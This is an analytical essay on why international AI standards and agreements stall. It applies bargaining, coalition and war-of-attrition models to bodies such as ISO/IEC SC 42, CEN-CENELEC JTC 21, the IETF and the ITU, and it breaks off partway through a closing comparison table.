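The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that in nearly all international cooperation, states first have to bargain over which of many possible deals to adopt and then have to enforce the one they choose. He objected to asking whether an issue is a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. He modelled the two stages together and found that what helps with one can hinder the other.

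In Fearon's model, states enforce a deal by threatening to retaliate. If one state cheats, the other eventually finds out and cooperation ends, so a state keeps its word if the benefits of continuing outweigh what it could gain before it is caught. Suppose that an equal deal gives each side 0.5 a year, that cheating brings in 10 a year until the other side responds, that each loses 1 a year once cooperation has collapsed, and that both discount future payoffs by 10% a year. By Fearon's formula, the deal holds if the victim detects a violation and responds within about 18 months. An unequal deal needs better monitoring, because the side that gets less from it has less to lose if it collapses. If that side gets only 0.2 a year, it will cheat unless it expects a response within about 14 months.

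For AI, detection may be the hardest part. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss a proposed device that would sit alongside a chip and report how the chip's owner uses it, in a way others could verify. They suggest that two blocs that don't trust each other could each build one of two security processors, and that the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each bloc could then trust the result without trusting the other's hardware. Inspectors would also test a sample of finished devices. If they tested one in a thousand and 1,000 devices were compromised, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one compromised device. This is a design idea with many unsolved engineering problems, and existing commercial security hardware would often not be good enough for it.

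Better detection makes a deal easier to keep, but the parties then have more reason to fight over its terms. A state that expects an agreement to bind it for 30 years has a lot to gain from holding out for the better version. Fearon's formula for the average time until agreement shows how the pieces fit together:

delay = g / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g))

Here g is the gap between the two deals on offer, r is the rate at which states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are what each state loses per year without an agreement. In Fearon's example, g is 1, both losses are 5 and r is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the chance of agreement within the first year is about 63%. If the states care more about the future, so that r is 5%, the average delay doubles to two years and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to 39%. If r stays at 10% but each state loses 10 per year without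 an agreement, the average delay is six months. These figures assume that neither side concedes at the start, though the model allows for that too.

A stronger diagnosis speeds up agreement by making delay more harmful, but in the three-actor example it also widened the range of rules in dispute, which slows agreement. Which effect is larger depends on the case. Fearon notes that Snidal, in another article, had also suggested that a longer future might make states care more about the terms, but had expected the stability of coordination to outweigh this.

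When states expect that nobody could enforce an agreement, they have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them to talk about monitoring, sign something vague or not negotiate at all. Weak declarations on AI may therefore result from poor verification as much as from disagreement over remedies. For the same reason, studies of serious negotiations will tend to underestimate the enforcement problem, because they leave out the cases where enforcement looked hopeless.

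Fearon's best-documented evidence comes from trade. In the Kennedy Round of tariff talks, governments made the key concessions only in 1967, just before the US executive's authority to negotiate ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass as each waited for the other to back down on farm subsidies. He argues that governments bargained so hard because they expected the result to bind them.

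Fearon reads the early Cold War in the same way. In 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Dulles seems to have been waiting for better terms. Matthew Evangelista, whose research Fearon draws on, concluded instead that most American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching. If Evangelista is right, there was no bargaining range. A government waiting for better terms looks the same from outside as one that prefers no agreement, so it is hard to explain why a government rejects a treaty on AI.

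Evidence from economic sanctions is a reason not to overstate the importance of bargaining. Drezner (2000) found that multilateral sanctions fail mainly because they are hard to enforce. Governments backslide, and private actors evade the sanctions for profit. A costly AI safety rule would probably face similar trouble, since a government that joins in good faith still has to make its companies comply.

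### What the models leave out

Using a line from 0 upwards assumes that negotiators can always find a rule in between, but sometimes they can't. If the only options are a voluntary code at 1 and a treaty at 6, the first actor rejects the treaty even with an s of 3. The group ends up with the code, although all three would have accepted something as strict as 5. Fearon's model is similarly limited because the states in it can choose between only two deals. He concedes that in standard bargaining models, states that can propose anything in between and know each other's preferences usually agree at once.

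Real negotiations also cover more than one issue. A government that cares much more about how strict a rule is than about which forum supervises it can trade concessions with one that has the opposite priorities. But adding an issue can also create new opponents, for instance if a text on civilian AI starts to cover military uses.

Side payments can also widen the range. In the original example, with s at 0, the group can go no higher than 2. Moving the rule to 4 would leave the first actor 2 units worse off and each of the others 2 units better off. If the units are comparable, the others could together give the first actor 3 units, perhaps in technology or market access, and all three would be better off. Side payments don't help in the game where each government has a large home market, because the two payoffs add up to 6 whether or not the standards match, so a common standard creates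 no surplus to share.

Threats can have the same effect as payments. When British objections stalled talks on the Single European Act in the 1980s, France and Germany raised the prospect of a free trade area between themselves. Being left out would have hurt Britain. A threat of this kind works like a higher s, but only against a party that the others can do without.

The models are weakest on what the actors know. The first assumes that everyone knows how much each actor fears failure. In practice, an actor with an s of 3 has reason to pretend its s is 0, because the group's limit then stays at 2, much closer to the actor's own ideal. Fearon's second model allows for this. The states that lose least from having no agreement hold out longest, and the others can find out who is bluffing only by waiting. A government may therefore be more worried about AI than it admits in negotiations.

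Ignorance can also help, because developers who don't know which arrangement will favour them have less to fight over. Torges points out that they can still see that a conflict would be bad for everyone. In the game above, they don't yet know whether they are A or B. This is an argument for choosing a standard before companies have built products around it. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* is consistent with this, since it linked slower standard-setting at the IETF between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts that came with rapid commercialisation.

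Finally, governments and companies are made up of groups that can disagree with one another. König and Finke (2007) describe how all 25 EU governments signed a draft treaty reforming the Union, even though the British, Danish and Swedish governments opposed the reforms. The French government supported the draft, but French voters rejected it in a 2005 referendum. Domestic politics can also stop a compromise from being proposed. A leader who has spent months getting ministries and industry groups to back one position may find it very hard to go back to them with another, even if the new position is well within the range both sides would accept.

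## How alliances form around standards and why committees stall

Firms, and to a lesser extent governments, can often choose whom they negotiate with, whereas the parties in the bargaining models are fixed. A company that dislikes one group's direction can join another or start its own, so some disagreements over remedies lead to rival alliances before any committee has to deal with them.

### Who joins whom

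In 1988 computer companies divided into two alliances, each sponsoring its own standard for the Unix operating system. Axelrod, Mitchell and colleagues (1995), in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances*, used the episode to illustrate a theory about which firms join together. They assumed that a firm gains more from a larger alliance, and less from one that contains its rivals, especially close ones. They predicted that the alliances would be Nash equilibria, meaning that no single firm would do better by switching sides.

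A simple formula with these properties is

U = S − aD − bC

Here U is what a firm gets from an alliance, and S is the combined size of the alliance's members, including the firm. D is the combined size of the firm's distant rivals in the alliance, and C is that of its close rivals. The weights a and b measure how much the firm minds distant and close rivals, respectively, and b is larger than a because the firm minds close rivals more.

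In an invented example, Ash (size 5) and Beech (size 4) sell competing AI models, while Cedar (size 3) and Elm (size 2) sell competing testing software. All other pairs are distant rivals. In this example, a is 0.5 and b is 2. Ash and Cedar are in one alliance, and Beech and Elm are in the other.

| Firm | U if it stays | U if it switches |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 6.5 | 2 |
| Beech | 5 | 0.5 |
| Cedar | 5.5 | 3 |
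| Elm | 4 | 1.5 |

Nobody gains by switching alliances. The only other stable arrangement is the one in which Cedar and Elm trade places. So the theory doesn't always give a single answer, but both stable arrangements in this example put close rivals on opposite sides.

The Unix case is a useful illustration of the theory, but it covers only nine companies choosing between two alliances, in one industry and one year, so it can't show how well the theory works elsewhere.

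The formula doesn't depend on what the firms believe. Even if Ash and Beech agreed that AI models could help someone build a biological weapon, and wanted the same test for it, Ash would still lose 4.5 by moving to Beech's alliance. It would move only if it valued the agreement at more than 4.5, which is more than Beech's entire size. The research on offshore oil leasing suggests the same conclusion.

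A coalition whose members agree only on the risks therefore has a better chance if its standard covers something they don't compete on. If b fell to 0.5 in the example, each firm would welcome all the others, and the only stable arrangement would be a single alliance of four. A common format for reporting accidents might work this way, but a test that Ash's model passes and Beech's fails would not.

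Firms can also join both sides of a standards contest. M’Chirgui, Chanel and Calcei (2010), in *Why are some coalitions more successful than others in setting standards?*, studied companies that did so in the contest between Blu-ray and HD-DVD, two formats for high-definition video discs. Joining both probably protects a company against backing the loser, but it also means that members may be less committed to an alliance than their membership suggests.

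Governments have rivals too, and a recent simulation gives a rough picture of how rivalry might shape their alliances. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the governments, companies and other bodies that AI policies affect. The researchers built each simulated actor from dated public records such as votes, company filings and lobbying disclosures. Thirteen of these actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which crossed the boundary between the United States and China. When the researchers told the actors to reach across it, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

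This is weak evidence about real governments. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about Chinese and American rivalry and may simply be reproducing it, and public records capture official statements better than private negotiations. The thirteen actors also appear to have been responding to the American controls on chip exports to China of October 2022, a subject on which a joint position was very unlikely. Le and colleagues attribute the jump from none to 37 to the instruction, so the result mostly shows that language models follow instructions.

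Another of their cases suggests a way around the problem of choosing partners. The simulation paired Nvidia with Microsoft for an American pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power. Both companies did commit resources, worth $30 million and $20 million, but they made no deal with each other. They were among six firms that made separate commitments to the federal programme. A convener like this may be able to bring in firms or governments that would never choose one another as allies.

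### Why a committee can be slow when everyone wants a standard

Rivals on the same committee may each hold out for their own proposal. In 1988 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared committees with markets as ways to settle the coordination game described earlier, in which each side wants a common standard but prefers its own. In a market, each firm can start selling its own version, and if both do, their products are incompatible. A committee adopts nothing until one side gives way. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) summarises the 1988 finding that a committee is more likely than a market to reach a common standard but is slow on average.

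Economists call this kind of contest a war of attrition. Waiting costs both sides, and the first to give up loses. In the simplest version, the winner gets W and the loser gets L once they agree, neither gets anything before then, and both discount the future at a rate r. A side that waits a little longer puts off receiving L, which costs it rL per year. But the other side may concede in the meantime, which would gain it W − L. The costs and benefits of waiting balance when each side concedes at a yearly rate of

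rL / (W − L)

If r is 0.1, W is 4 and L is 2, each side concedes at a rate of 0.1 per year. Either side can end the wait by conceding, so the rates add up to 0.2 and the expected delay is five years. If W is 3 instead, each side concedes at a rate of 0.2 per year and the expected delay is two and a half years.

The wait uses up everything the sides were fighting over. In the five-year case, each side's expected payoff after discounting is 2, which it could have had by conceding on the first day. Tossing a coin on the first day would have given each side 3 on average. Greater impatience doesn't help. If r doubles to 0.2, the expected delay falls to two and a half years, but payoffs are discounted twice as fast, so each side's expected payoff is still 2.

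Whether agreement on the risks shortens the delay depends on how it changes the payoffs. Suppose both sides come to see the danger as more serious, and any common standard becomes worth 2 more to each. The payoffs rise from 4 and 2 to 6 and 4, and the expected delay falls from five years to two and a half. But if greater concern doubles the original payoffs, to 8 and 4, the delay stays at five years, because each side also cares more about getting its own version.

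The loser's payoff matters most when it is small. If the winner's payoff (W) is 4 and the loser's (L) is 0.5, the expected delay is 35 years, and if L is zero, neither side ever concedes. Farrell and Simcoe assume that both sides prefer either standard to none. That is reasonable for a protocol but much less so for a dispute over binding law, where a government may consider a binding rule worse than no rule and so have no reason to concede.

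Standards bodies discourage companies from paying rivals to drop their proposals, though such payments might end the wait. The payments could cause trouble under antitrust law, and some companies would submit weak proposals just to be bought off.

### What the waiting buys

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, a war of attrition between two proposals selects the better one, whereas a coin toss would pick the worse one half the time. Each sponsor knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. A sponsor with a better proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer.

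The delay can be very long. Suppose that quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that r is 0.1, and that W and L are 4 and 2, each multiplied by the quality of the standard adopted. Farrell and Simcoe's formula then implies that the sponsor of a proposal with quality q concedes after −10 × ln(1 − q²) years. A committee choosing between proposals of quality 0.3 and 0.9 finishes in about 11 months, when the weaker sponsor gives up. With proposals of quality 0.8 and 0.9, it takes about ten years, for an improvement of only 0.1. Committees are therefore slowest when both proposals are good and choosing the better one gains little.

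Actors can have other reasons to hold out. Small firms are often keener than large ones to have a standard, as Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge, so the contest may favour large firms' proposals whatever their quality. An AI developer that sells its models well without a safety standard could hold out longer than almost anyone. Sometimes everyone expects one participant to set the standard, so the others concede at once. IBM may once have played that role in computing, and AT&T in American telecommunications.

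The International Electrotechnical Commission reported in 1991 that it took 87 months on average to develop a standard. By 1999 it claimed to finish a fifth of its standards in under three years. These figures don't separate the time spent on arguments between rivals from the time spent on engineering or paperwork.

### What happened when companies joined the IETF

Simcoe tried to separate the two at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). His data cover 3,521 drafts that its working groups, or committees, received between 1993 and 2003, and he analysed the 2,601 that were revised at least once. As the internet became more commercial, the share of IETF participants who came from private companies rose from roughly half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

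Simcoe measured commercial interest in each working group with his "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of organisations on the group's mailing list whose addresses ended in .com or .net. Simply comparing groups with high and low percentages would be misleading, however, because companies might be drawn to harder technical problems that take longer anyway.

IETF working groups produce standards, which the IETF endorses, and informational and experimental documents, which it does not. Both go through the same process, often in the same group. Companies have little reason to fight over documents the IETF doesn't endorse, so Simcoe used these as a control group. If commercial participation slowed the standards but not the other documents, conflict over the standards was the likely cause of the delay.

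Simcoe found that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document. Commercial participation in the working groups rose by about 30 points over the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months. The average standard took 774 days. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when he compared documents within the same working group, and rose to 12.3 when he corrected for the possibility that some controversial drafts were no longer being pursued as standards. The total delay could therefore be between about five months and a year.

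The effect was strongest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were launching new products, and weaker for the older protocols that carry data across the network. AI standards are more like the first group. The IETF requires only "rough consensus", which a working group's chair can declare over some objections, so a body that gives every participant a veto would presumably suffer more from the same conflict.

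This evidence is fairly good but not conclusive. Mailing-list addresses show who took part but not what they stood to gain. Simcoe also tried a measure based on the patents held by the companies proposing standards, and it had no clear effect on the gap between standards and other documents. He didn't study agreements between governments or safety rules that somebody has to enforce.

Standards with authors from universities and non-profits took about five months longer, again relative to unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade. A company can license a patent, or give way in one committee in return for support in another, but an academic who works on one or two standards can't. This result is less secure than the main one, because it shrank to about three months and lost statistical significance when he compared documents within the same group. If it holds,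 experts from universities and non-profits may be slower to get a proposal through a committee of companies.

Some delay is worthwhile. In Simcoe's own model, unlike in Farrell and Simcoe's, proposals improve while the committee deliberates, and members can make concessions. The delay becomes too long only if members have private stakes in the outcome and can't compensate one another cheaply.

### Ways to shorten the wait

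Farrell and Simcoe doubt that meeting more often would shorten delays much. If members are holding out against each other, the length of the wait depends on what they stand to gain or lose, and extra meetings don't change that. *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization* (Farrell, 1996) discusses other changes, including earlier starts and different voting rules and patent policies.

Committees that start before companies have products to defend save time, but they know less about what the standard will need to do, which makes it harder to pick the better proposal. The internet's original addressing system used 32-bit addresses, which allowed for about 4.3 billion of them, and its designers did not anticipate how many the world would want. A test for dangerous capabilities in AI models could become outdated much sooner than that system did.

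Farrell and Simcoe also consider a neutral participant who can't tell which proposal is better but can break the deadlock by choosing one at random. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the best time to do so is after about 14 months, when every sponsor whose proposal is below one-third in quality has already conceded. If W is 3 instead of 4, the best time is after about 17 months, because the contest sorts good proposals from bad ones faster.

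Sponsors who are confident in their proposals will dislike choosing a standard by lottery, and companies may not adopt the winner. A formal lottery would also encourage people to enter poor proposals. Farrell and Simcoe therefore prefer to give neutral members a deciding vote. Some bodies already allow a large majority to overrule objectors. OASIS, a consortium that develops software standards, let two-thirds of its members approve a text if no more than a quarter objected. A technical committee can probably find neutral members among academics or users, but it would be much harder to find a tie-breaker that both the US and Chinese governments accepted.

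Standards bodies can also narrow the gap between winning and losing directly. Many require members to disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable terms, which reduces W and probably raises L. A smaller prize may weaken companies' incentive to develop good proposals, but it also arrives sooner. Farrell and Simcoe find that the net effect on this incentive can be positive or negative, and that it may be positive if companies' private stakes were very large to begin with. Patent rules would probably achieve less for AI safety standards, because a developer's main stake is likely to be the cost of the test or the sales it would lose if its model failed, and a licence doesn't affect either.

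Committees sometimes lower the stakes by adopting both competing proposals. The committee that wrote V.42, a standard for computer modems, ended an impasse by including two protocols. Products can comply with such a standard and still not work together, so somebody has to pay for converters.

Finally, members who can't agree may leave and form separate consortia. This works well if they turn out to want different things. Among the early wireless standards, Bluetooth came to be used over short distances and Wi-Fi over longer ones, while a third, HomeRF, disappeared. But a consortium can also make its members less willing to compromise when they return to the main committee. A committee on ultra-wideband wireless at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers disbanded after three years because its factions, each with its own consortium, could not agree.

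Separate consortia also let companies choose a favourable forum. In a model by Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, which Simcoe describes, a company takes its technology to the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade users to adopt it. This may do little harm with a wireless protocol, because users soon notice its faults, but an AI developer could choose a fairly lenient safety test without losing customers' trust in the certificate.

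## What AI standards bodies have agreed and where they have stuck

Technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to agree on common ethical ones. Von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) set out to explain this contrast in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*.

She uses three variables. *Actors* are the members of a standards organisation, such as engineers or governments. *Issues* are the subjects its standards cover. *Games* are the strategic situations members face when they try to set a standard on an issue. Engineers who want two systems to exchange data are probably in something like the coordination game described earlier, whereas a government asked to accept another government's idea of privacy may prefer no standard.

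Von Ingersleben-Seip calls her empirical analysis preliminary, and her variables are hard to separate. She starts from a contrast between experts handling technical issues and governments handling ethical ones, so either the people or the subject could explain the result. More recent cases help because they pair people and subjects differently. In Europe, technical experts have had to write standards that protect fundamental rights, and governments at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) have dealt with interoperability.

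Some separate evidence suggests that cooperation depends partly on who the actors are. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes significant academic cooperation and some industry cooperation between the United States and China, despite limited cooperation between their governments. China has been the largest source of collaborators for American researchers since 2017, when it overtook the UK. But writing a paper together is much easier than agreeing on a standard, because co-authors choose each other and nobody else has to follow their conclusions.

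Researchers also disagree about why governments resist common ethical standards. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on markets for private AI regulators, summarises two explanations from von Ingersleben-Seip's study. One is that countries hold very different values. The other is that ethical standards are public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped produce them, so each country leaves the work to others. *Both eyes open* accepts the first explanation but argues that her data don't support the second.

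The two explanations predict different behaviour. A free rider has no reason to stop others from writing the standard, whereas a government that dislikes the standard's content will try to block or rewrite it. American conduct before the ITU's 2026 conference, described below, fits the second explanation better.

### How SC 42 agreed on a management process

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, is probably the best example of rivals working together. In November 2025 it had 51 participating members and 26 observers, including the national standards bodies of the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, according to Hennessy and Mügge in *European standardization in flux*. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) counted 39 participating members the year before.

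No single member can block a standard. Under ISO and IEC's shared directives, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If all 51 participating members and no one else voted, 13 votes against would stop a draft, even if the other 38, more than two-thirds, were in favour. A country that dislikes a text therefore needs about a dozen allies to block it, and a country without them has reason to ask for changes it can accept.

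SC 42 had 82 standards published or in development by November 2025. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) lists working groups on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational approaches. The number of standards is weak evidence of agreement, because a committee can publish many by avoiding whatever its members dispute. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and finds that companies are unsure which rules and standards to follow.

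The subcommittee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in 2023. It describes an AI management system, the policies and procedures by which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. The organisation has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, set criteria for judging risks, assess its systems against them, address the risks it finds, and audit and improve the management system. An annex lists controls, but an organisation can leave some out if it explains why.

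The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk. Suppose two companies sell software that screens job applicants. One withdraws any model that wrongly rejects more than 2% of qualified people, and the other allows up to 10%. Both could hold a valid certificate, provided each had set its limit through the required process and kept to it. Governments that would never agree on a limit can therefore accept the same standard.

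Two other international standards similarly make assessments easier to compare without defining an acceptable result. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), ISO/IEC 42005 sets out an eight-step method for assessing an AI system's impact, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the competence of people who audit AI management systems.

SC 42 has also addressed ethics directly in ISO/IEC 24368, which covers ethical and societal concerns about AI. This does not contradict von Ingersleben-Seip, because the document is a technical report, which gives information and contains no requirements. Members could agree on a list of concerns because the report did not require them to act on it.

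The members may also favour management-system standards. They are national standards bodies, usually with a general remit. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* argues that these bodies mostly lack deep technical expertise in AI compared with governments' specialist AI safety institutes, which can take part only by advising their national body or getting an expert nominated. General standards bodies had already written management-system standards for quality and the environment, so they may have found it natural to write one for AI.

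### What the EU asked of its own committee

The EU needed something more specific. Its AI Act places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but leaves much of the technical detail to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission finalised a request to CEN and CENELEC, which set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) for AI. The request covered ten subjects:

- risk management
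- data quality and governance
- record-keeping
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment, meaning how a provider or an outside body checks that a system complies

The Commission originally wanted the standards by 30 April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and released their first draft standard for the Act, on quality management, for public comment at the end of October 2025. Around then, Hennessy and Mügge counted 40 JTC 21 projects published or in development, 31 of them intended as harmonised standards.

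Part of the trouble was that the EU did not adopt the AI Act until 2024, so for the first year the drafters were writing standards for a law that could still change. JTC 21 was also the biggest technical committee in CEN and CENELEC, with more than 1,000 experts taking part.

The subject matter was harder still. European product standards usually deal with safety, but these also have to protect people from discrimination and other rights violations. Engineers can specify how to measure bias in a hiring system, for instance by comparing the proportions of men and women it recommends. But if it recommends 30% of the men and 24% of equally qualified women, no one can tell from the measurement alone whether the system is acceptable. Hennessy and Mügge say that how much bias to tolerate is an ethical question, beyond the technical expertise of standards bodies.

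JTC 21, the European committee, could have saved time by adopting international standards. Agreements between the European and international bodies allow this, with or without amendments, and about 20 projects at SC 42, the international committee, overlapped with JTC 21's programme. But ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious candidate for quality management, turned out to be unsuitable.

ISO/IEC 42001 differs from the AI Act in two ways. The first is how risk is defined. ISO generally defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which in a management standard are the organisation's own. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If a bank's software unfairly refuses loans, the bank may see a risk of fines and lost customers, while under the Act, the risk is harm to the applicants. Second, ISO/IEC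 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products, and a well-managed company can still sell a harmful one. Members of JTC 21 told Hennessy and Mügge that they were amending the international text to fit the Act.

Both groups could have described their subject as managing the risks of AI, and some experts sat on both committees. The common wording hid a disagreement about whose losses counted. That disagreement became a practical problem once somebody had to use the standard to show compliance with a law.

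Participants also distrust the way JTC 21 works. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the European bodies are heavily skewed towards the technology industry, so companies are writing the rules for their own products. The organisation campaigns against corporate lobbying and is not neutral, but the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how these standards were being developed. Civil society groups do have firmer rights in Europe than internationally. Recognised European groups can join the committees by right, whereas some ISO and IEC committees have rejected applications from the European Trade Union Confederation and two other organisations. Wider participation probably makes JTC 21's work more legitimate but also slower.

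Hennessy and Mügge don't estimate how much of the delay came from each cause. Their account shows fairly clearly what people were arguing about, but unlike Simcoe's comparison of IETF documents, it can't separate the delay caused by arguments from the time taken by ordinary drafting. It also rests partly on ten off-the-record interviews with people they could reach, so other researchers can't check all of it.

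### How the Commission intervened

Once the European bodies accept a request, the Commission formally has no say in their internal decisions or in what a standard contains. But it decides whether to cite the finished standard in the Official Journal, and without that citation, following the standard creates no presumption of compliance with the law. This near-veto at the end of the process lets the Commission influence the drafting well before then.

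The European Commission acknowledged that its officials were following discussions in JTC 21, the committee drafting Europe's AI standards, much more closely than they normally would. Two committee members told Hennessy and Mügge that officials had also objected when drafts departed from the AI Act, though the researchers treat this claim with caution. Independent consultants ordinarily assess whether a standard fits the law, but the Commission planned to assess the AI standards itself.

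The European Commission had already pushed to change who could decide on standards. In 2022 it complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, than the organisations representing all interested parties. An EU regulation that December gave national standards bodies exclusive power over decisions on standards the Commission requests. The Commission also gave ETSI a secondary role when it drafted its request for AI standards. These steps reduced the power of individual companies to hold up a standard, but did not address disagreements within or between national delegations.

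In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC announced what they called exceptional measures, under which a small drafting group would finish the six most delayed drafts before the regular working groups saw them again. Using a smaller group is a direct way to shorten delays because fewer people can hold out for their own version. National bodies, including the American one and some in Europe, expressed concern. CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted their institutional partners, but Hennessy and Mügge stop short of claiming that the Commission ordered the change.

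The measures also have a drawback. Companies and governments accept a standard partly because they had a chance to object to it. If a small group settles the disputed points, those who lost may raise their objections again in the wider committee, or with the European Commission when it decides whether to cite the standard. Hennessy and Mügge warn that hostile public interference could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation more broadly, and note press reports that trust between the European and international committees was already eroding.

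### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027. A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but it then has to work out what a phrase such as "appropriate" accuracy requires and persuade a regulator that its reading is right. The standards were still unfinished as the dates approached, so companies could argue that the EU was about to enforce duties without an agreed way to meet them.

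The Commission accepted much of this argument. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other guidance, with final dates in case these took too long. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the first group of duties to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. These dates are 16 months and a year later than planned, respectively.

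The postponement also changed the incentives of JTC 21's members. Under the original dates, everyone in the committee who expected to sell high-risk systems in Europe had something to lose if there was no standard by August 2026. Now they have less to lose, at least for the time being. Members who would rather not have the duties might even gain from further delay, if they think it will lead to another postponement. Hennessy and Mügge don't report anyone stalling for this reason, and the extra time may well produce better standards. But when a legislature waits for a committee to finish a standard, it gives the committee's members some influence over when the law starts, as well as over how companies comply with it.

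The Commission can limit this influence because the AI Act lets it write *common specifications*, its own technical rules, if the standards bodies miss their deadline or produce something inadequate. That makes holding out riskier for companies, since officials might write a stricter text. But if the Commission used this power, it would lose much of the expertise and acceptance that led the EU to rely on standards bodies.

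### A vocabulary for publishers at the IETF

The IETF has had trouble with a narrower task, giving publishers a standard way to state how AI may use their content. Websites have long used a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages they may fetch, but it was designed before companies collected web pages to train AI models. The IETF formed its AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to develop a standard, and participants broadly accept that publishers need one.

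The work has two parts. The first is a vocabulary of possible uses that a publisher could allow or refuse. The second is a typical network standard, a method of attaching those preferences to content through robots.txt or through the information a web server sends with a page.

Members disagree about the vocabulary. A newspaper may want to appear in search results but not want its articles used for AI. A search engine may now show a list of links, a short extract, or an answer that an AI model has written from several articles. If "search" covers all three, the newspaper can refuse the written answer only by giving up its links too. Separate terms would let it keep its links and ask for payment for the rest. The definition therefore affects each side's bargaining power, even though the standard would not compel AI companies to respect anyone's preferences.

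The group aimed to submit both documents for approval by August 2025, but neither was finished by the end of the year. The delay fits Simcoe's results for standards close to the applications people use. It also suggests that "technical" is too broad a category in von Ingersleben-Seip's explanation. Agreeing on a vocabulary would normally count as technical work, but here each definition helps some companies at the expense of others.

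### What 179 states agreed in Doha

The ITU is a test case in which governments are the main actors. Its highest decision-making body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. The conference can vote, but states usually seek consensus.

Governments first adopted a resolution on AI at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) in 2022. CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), a common proposal from European telecommunications administrations, had called for a resolution on AI "in support of telecommunications" and the UN's 2030 development agenda. Delegates agreed to draft a resolution but were wary of duplicating other work or extending the ITU's mandate, according to Access Partnership's *The ITU’s Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022). The adopted text, the ITU's *Resolution 214* (2022), dropped the development agenda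 from its title but still recalled it in the first paragraph. By 2026, the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* grouped the organization's AI activities under three headings, one of which was "Standards and Policy".

Governments disagreed over policy before the next ITU Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha in November 2026. CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* reported that the United States proposed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the resolution, remove its references to shared concerns, and prohibit ITU work that supported AI governance, regulation or ethics. In June, EU governments had agreed on a different approach in the Council of the EU's *ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026 (Doha, 9-27 November 2026)* (2026). They wanted digital standards that were human-centred and based on human rights, but within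 the ITU's mandate.

The American proposal is hard to explain as free riding, because the United States tried to stop the ITU's work on ethics, which suggests it objected to the content or to the ITU's involvement. It also wanted to delete the shared concerns from the resolution, so the dispute was partly about whether to include a common diagnosis.

The conference still reached consensus. Its 179 participating states agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support the development of international AI standards and best practices for communications systems, and to help developing countries build the necessary skills (IT-Online, 2026). Of these states, 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of the conference's decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

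It is harder to establish what they gave up to get there, because the ITU restricted the Final Acts to authorised users and the public has only its closing summary. The summary uses the term "AI", which suggests that the American change of name had little success. It does not mention AI ethics, regulation or governance. This may mean that the United States largely won the argument over scope, but a short press announcement could also omit paragraphs that are in the resolution.

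Governments had also avoided the subject two months earlier, at an ITU policy forum in the Bahamas. Participants adopted five Opinions, on digital divides, environmental sustainability, resilience, space connectivity and innovation (IT-Online, 2026). None was devoted to AI, even though the Opinions were non-binding.

### What separates the quick agreements from the slow ones

The four bodies differ in who decides and in what their texts would do to the people affected.

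| Body | Who decides | Main subject | Effect of the text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | National bodies, by a large majority | How an organisation manages AI | Voluntary certification | ISO/IEC 42001 published in 2023 |
| JTC 21 | National bodies, with the Commission deciding on citation | Requirements for high-risk systems | Presumption of meeting the AI Act | Missed its April 2025 deadline |
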